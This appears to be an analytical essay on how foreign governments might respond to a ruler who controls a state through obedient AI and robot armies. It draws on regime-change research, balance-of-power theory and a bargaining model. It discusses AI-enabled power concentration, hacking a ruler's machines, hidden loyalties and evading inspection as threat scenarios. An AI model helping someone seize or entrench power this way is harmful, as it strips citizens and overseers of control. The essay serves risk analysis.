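The political scientist Alexander Downes has counted about 120 leaders whom foreign powers forced out between 1816 and 2011, or about six a decade worldwide, according to Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous*. *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure*, a review on the website of the anti-war campaign World BEYOND War, reports that five powerful states account for 90 of the 153 interveners in Downes's figures, some of which acted together. The five are the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, Germany (including Prussia) and France. A ruler on good terms with the great powers would therefore have much less to fear.

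These are only the successes. *Covert Regime Change* (2018), by the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, counts 64 covert and six overt American attempts to change foreign regimes during the Cold War. War on the Rocks (2019) reports that more than 60% of the covert attempts failed.

The success of regime change attempts varied a lot by method. Downes and O'Rourke's *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* reports that support for foreign dissidents toppled the government in only about 10% of cases, and that attempts to assassinate leaders repeatedly failed. Coups worked better, as in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954.

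A coup needs people inside the regime who can give orders to its forces. If AI has replaced those people, a foreign intelligence service can no longer back a coup, its most effective covert method. In 2019, the United States recognised Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's interim president and backed an uprising against Nicolás Maduro, which collapsed because the army wouldn't change sides. Machines that obeyed only Maduro couldn't have changed sides unless someone hacked them. Hacking might therefore replace bribery and persuasion as the main covert method, but nobody knows whether it would succeed more often.

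Open pressure has a poor record too. Downes and O'Rourke find that threats of force have removed leaders only in tiny states facing a great power that could easily invade. Stalin's threats did so in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. Writing in late 2025, they also noted that the United States had never ousted a foreign leader through air power alone. Leaders are hard to find from the air, soldiers seldom stage a coup while fighting a foreign enemy, and civilians can't easily organise a revolt under bombing.

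One-person rule would change the first two of these problems. There would be no soldiers to stage a coup, but the ruler might be a more rewarding target, since killing one person could leave the whole army without a commander.

Events in 2026 show why removing a ruler might not be enough to end a regime. Early in the year, the United States removed Maduro from power in Venezuela, but according to Foreign Affairs it let his coercive apparatus survive under his successor, Rodríguez. American and Israeli strikes then killed Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei. Fortune (2026) reports that about an hour after the first missiles hit, President Trump urged Iranians to seize control of their destiny. Soon after Khamenei's death, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that its implications were unclear. Responsible Statecraft's *Trump's regime change fantasies never stood a chance* draws on 22 surveys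 of Iranians since 2014 to argue that few held the views that would have made a popular overthrow likely.

A ruler could also prepare for assassination by instructing the machines to obey a chosen successor or to keep operating with no one in command. Without such instructions, control might pass to whoever got the codes first, which might well be the ruler's bodyguard or software supplier rather than the opposition.

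Invasion is the most reliable method, but it takes many troops. Downes and O'Rourke cite an estimate that invading Venezuela would take at least 50,000, and add that more than three times that number couldn't control Iraq, a country half the size, in 2003. A ruler's automated army might make the initial invasion much harder, but if the invaders had robots of their own, the occupation might be easier. Invasion would still be of little use against a ruler with nuclear weapons.

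### Why governments might prefer a deal

Even a successful removal often disappoints the government that carried it out. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, describes early success followed by later difficulty as typical in its review of Downes's book *Catastrophic Success*. The Allies changed the regimes of Germany, Japan and Italy in the Second World War, with heavy losses. But by Downes and O'Rourke's count, nearly half of the leaders whom foreigners put in power were later violently removed. Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, also find that imposing a new regime damages relations between the two countries more often than it improves them.

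A tyrant can also offer foreign governments concessions to stay away, though this doesn't guarantee safety. In 2025, Maduro offered to open all of Venezuela's existing and future oil and gold projects to American companies, redirect oil exports from China to the United States, and cut his country's contracts with Chinese, Iranian and Russian firms. Downes and O'Rourke call this arguably the most generous package any foreign adversary had offered an American administration in decades. Trump broke off the talks and removed Maduro from power a few months later.

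A ruler with advanced AI could offer foreign governments much more than oil, such as cheap access to that AI, medical discoveries or robots. If the ruler had seized the leading AI country, its allies might already depend on its software and would lose a great deal by breaking with it. Those allies might condemn the coup but still renew their software contracts.

West Africa has examples of both responses. In January 2017, the regional bloc ECOWAS sent troops into the Gambia after President Yahya Jammeh lost an election and refused to leave. He went into exile within days. When soldiers overthrew the president of Niger in 2023, ECOWAS threatened to use force but never did, and it lifted most of its sanctions the following year. The Gambia is tiny and surrounded by Senegal except on the coast, whereas Niger is one of the largest countries in Africa, and the juntas in neighbouring Mali and Burkina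 Faso promised to help defend it.

Many governments would not object in principle to one-person rule. About half of the world's countries are autocracies, according to a classification by V-Dem, a democracy research institute cited by 80,000 Hours. An autocratic government might fear a new dictator's army, but it would be unlikely to go to war to restore another country's parliament.

The ruler would have little reason to step down under pressure. In the Archigos dataset of political leaders, about four in five of those who lost power irregularly or to a foreign state suffered exile, imprisonment or death within a year, compared with about one in fourteen of those who left office by regular means. Goemans and colleagues point out that a leader who expects severe punishment may find it rational to escalate a conflict, even when doing so looks reckless to outsiders. Other governments would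 have to take this into account before threatening someone who controlled an army of drones and could not retire safely.

### When the ruler threatens other countries

Foreign governments have a much stronger reason to act when they might be next. Balance-of-power theory predicts that if one state threatens to dominate all the others, they will form alliances against it or build up their own forces, so no state succeeds. The political scientist Christopher Layne describes this as a seemingly ironclad rule of international history since about 1500. Napoleon and Hitler both lost to such alliances.

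The rule that states balance against a potential hegemon looks less secure outside modern Europe. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) present eight case studies of earlier or non-European systems, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome, and ancient India and China. In these cases, "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and examine how far this control spread across each system. They treat a state as balancing only if it is trying to check a power that could dominate the whole system, so an alliance against a troublesome neighbour doesn't count.

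They give several reasons why states fail to balance against a conqueror. Stopping one benefits every state, so each would rather leave it to the others. Distant states feel safe and wait, while weak ones nearby may submit in the hope of better treatment. Governments may disagree about which of several strong states is the real danger, and a coalition against the old hegemon can help a new one rise. The conqueror can worsen these problems by buying off some opponents while attacking others.

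A ruler with advanced AI could exploit all these weaknesses. The ruler might offer Japan protection, Brazil investment and Germany the newest robots, and each offer would make resistance harder to organise. Other governments would also find the danger harder to recognise, because they can't count unreleased AI models the way they count warships.

One reason the European record differs from the non-European one is that Europe repeatedly gained new powers from its edges, above all Russia and the United States, which joined the resistance to states at its centre. Today's system covers the whole world, so no new power can arrive from outside. Kaufman and colleagues also note that conquered peoples with a strong identity of their own tend to rebel, which makes large empires unstable. Obedient police robots could weaken this obstacle too. However, some states today have nuclear weapons, which Assyria's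 neighbours did not, and this may matter more than all the other differences.

Like sabotage, balancing by foreign governments would do little for the subjects of a ruler who doesn't expand abroad. It can even strengthen another tyrant, as when Stalin ended the war against Hitler in control of half of Europe.

### How AI-ruled states could accept one another

Several countries might come under one-person rule, perhaps because the technology had become cheap or because each government copied its rivals. Their rulers would then have to decide whether to fight or coexist. Clare's "one country is lost" path, which he thinks may be the most likely, requires only coexistence. 80,000 Hours points out that a ruler entrenched in one great power would still have a say in global matters, such as how countries divide up space.

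*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could keep an institution's goals unchanged for millions of years. Such an institution would be secure if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. Those powers could be democracies, dictatorships or a mixture. So a lasting order doesn't require one country to defeat the rest.

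A standard model of bargaining shows when two rulers would keep to a settlement. Let everything they could fight over be worth 100. Ruler A has a probability p of winning a war, and war costs each side c. A prefers peace if A's share under the settlement, s, is at least what A would expect from war. The same must be true for ruler B, who gets the rest:

s ≥ 100p − c and 100 − s ≥ 100(1 − p) − c

Together, these conditions require s to lie between 100p − c and 100p + c. If the two are equally strong and each would lose 20 by fighting, any share from 30 to 70 will keep the peace.

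Suppose A's economy then grows much faster than B's, and A's chance of winning rises to 80%. A would now expect 60 from a war, so an even split would no longer satisfy it. B could offer more, but A could demand the whole 100, because B would expect nothing from fighting either. If B foresees this, it may prefer to attack early, while it can still expect 30 from a war. A shift in power that both sides expect can therefore break a settlement before either side has become much stronger.

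Nuclear weapons make peace easier by making war more destructive. If war does 60 in damage to each side instead of 20, A expects to gain only 20 from fighting, even with an 80% chance of winning, so it would still accept an even split. A sudden breakthrough in AI could make peace harder by improving A's chance of winning and, if it let A disarm B, reducing the damage from war. If A's chance of winning (p) rose to almost 1 and the damage (c) fell to almost 0, A would accept only a deal that gave it nearly everything.

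#### Verification

Each ruler would therefore want to know whether the other was about to make such a breakthrough. They could let inspectors count chips and measure the electricity that data centres use. Inspectors would find it harder to check what the chips were doing, because the same data centre can be used to run a tax office or to design a better AI.

Sole rulers would also have a special reason to refuse inspection. An inspector who learned how a ruler's machines recognised orders might be able to take command of them. Foreign spies would find few human officials who could leak evidence of cheating. The rulers might get around these problems by jointly building an inspection system that reported only whether each side was keeping the agreement, but each would have to be sure the other hadn't tampered with it.

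#### Shared interests and personal ties

Rulers sometimes support one another because they fear the same kind of revolt. In 1849, Tsar Nicholas I sent a Russian army to help the Austrian emperor crush a revolution in Hungary. But a few years later, during the Crimean War, Austria sided diplomatically with Russia's enemies.

AI might weaken this bond further, since a ruler with a loyal robot army wouldn't need a neighbour's troops to put down a revolt. But the rulers would still fear foreign interference, so they could agree not to hack each other's police or arm each other's dissidents. This would be bad for the dissidents, because it would remove one of the few ways better AI abroad could help them.

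Long reigns might make agreements easier to keep. Goemans and colleagues looked at 122 international crises between countries that had faced each other before. When the same leaders met again, the challenger refused to give way in 72% of cases without an earlier settlement and 41% of cases with one. When the leaders had changed, an earlier settlement made no clear difference. The number of cases is small, and leaders who reach settlements may be more willing to compromise in the first place. Still, the pattern suggests that two dictators who expected to be in power for forty years might keep a bargain that their successors would not. If AI systems took over after the rulers died, the bargain could last as long as both systems kept the same aims.

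### Proposals for international agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes what they think governments should do. The United States and China make a deal to be much more open with each other about AI research and to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he ranked concentration of power second among the problems the plan tries to solve, after loss of control over AI and ahead of a third world war.

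He also thought that China and Russia would worry about an American lead, because superintelligent AI might undermine their governments, assassinate their leaders or cause revolutions. A deal that removed this fear would, like the sabotage scheme, make those leaders safer at home. Whether it reduced the risk of one-person rule would depend largely on each country's rules about who could give orders to the AI. Kokotajlo said he somewhat regretted that the scenario left serious domestic regulation until after the deal with China. He now thinks that passing it first would be more realistic and make the deal more likely.

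In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The proposed subjects don't include the capture of a state by one person. Burnham's main demand, that humans must always keep control of AI, doesn't rule it out either, since a dictator whose machines obeyed every order could honestly agree to it. Independent checks would be more useful if they covered military software and let inspectors look for secret loyalties, but the G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, whose leaders would have to agree to let the inspectors in.
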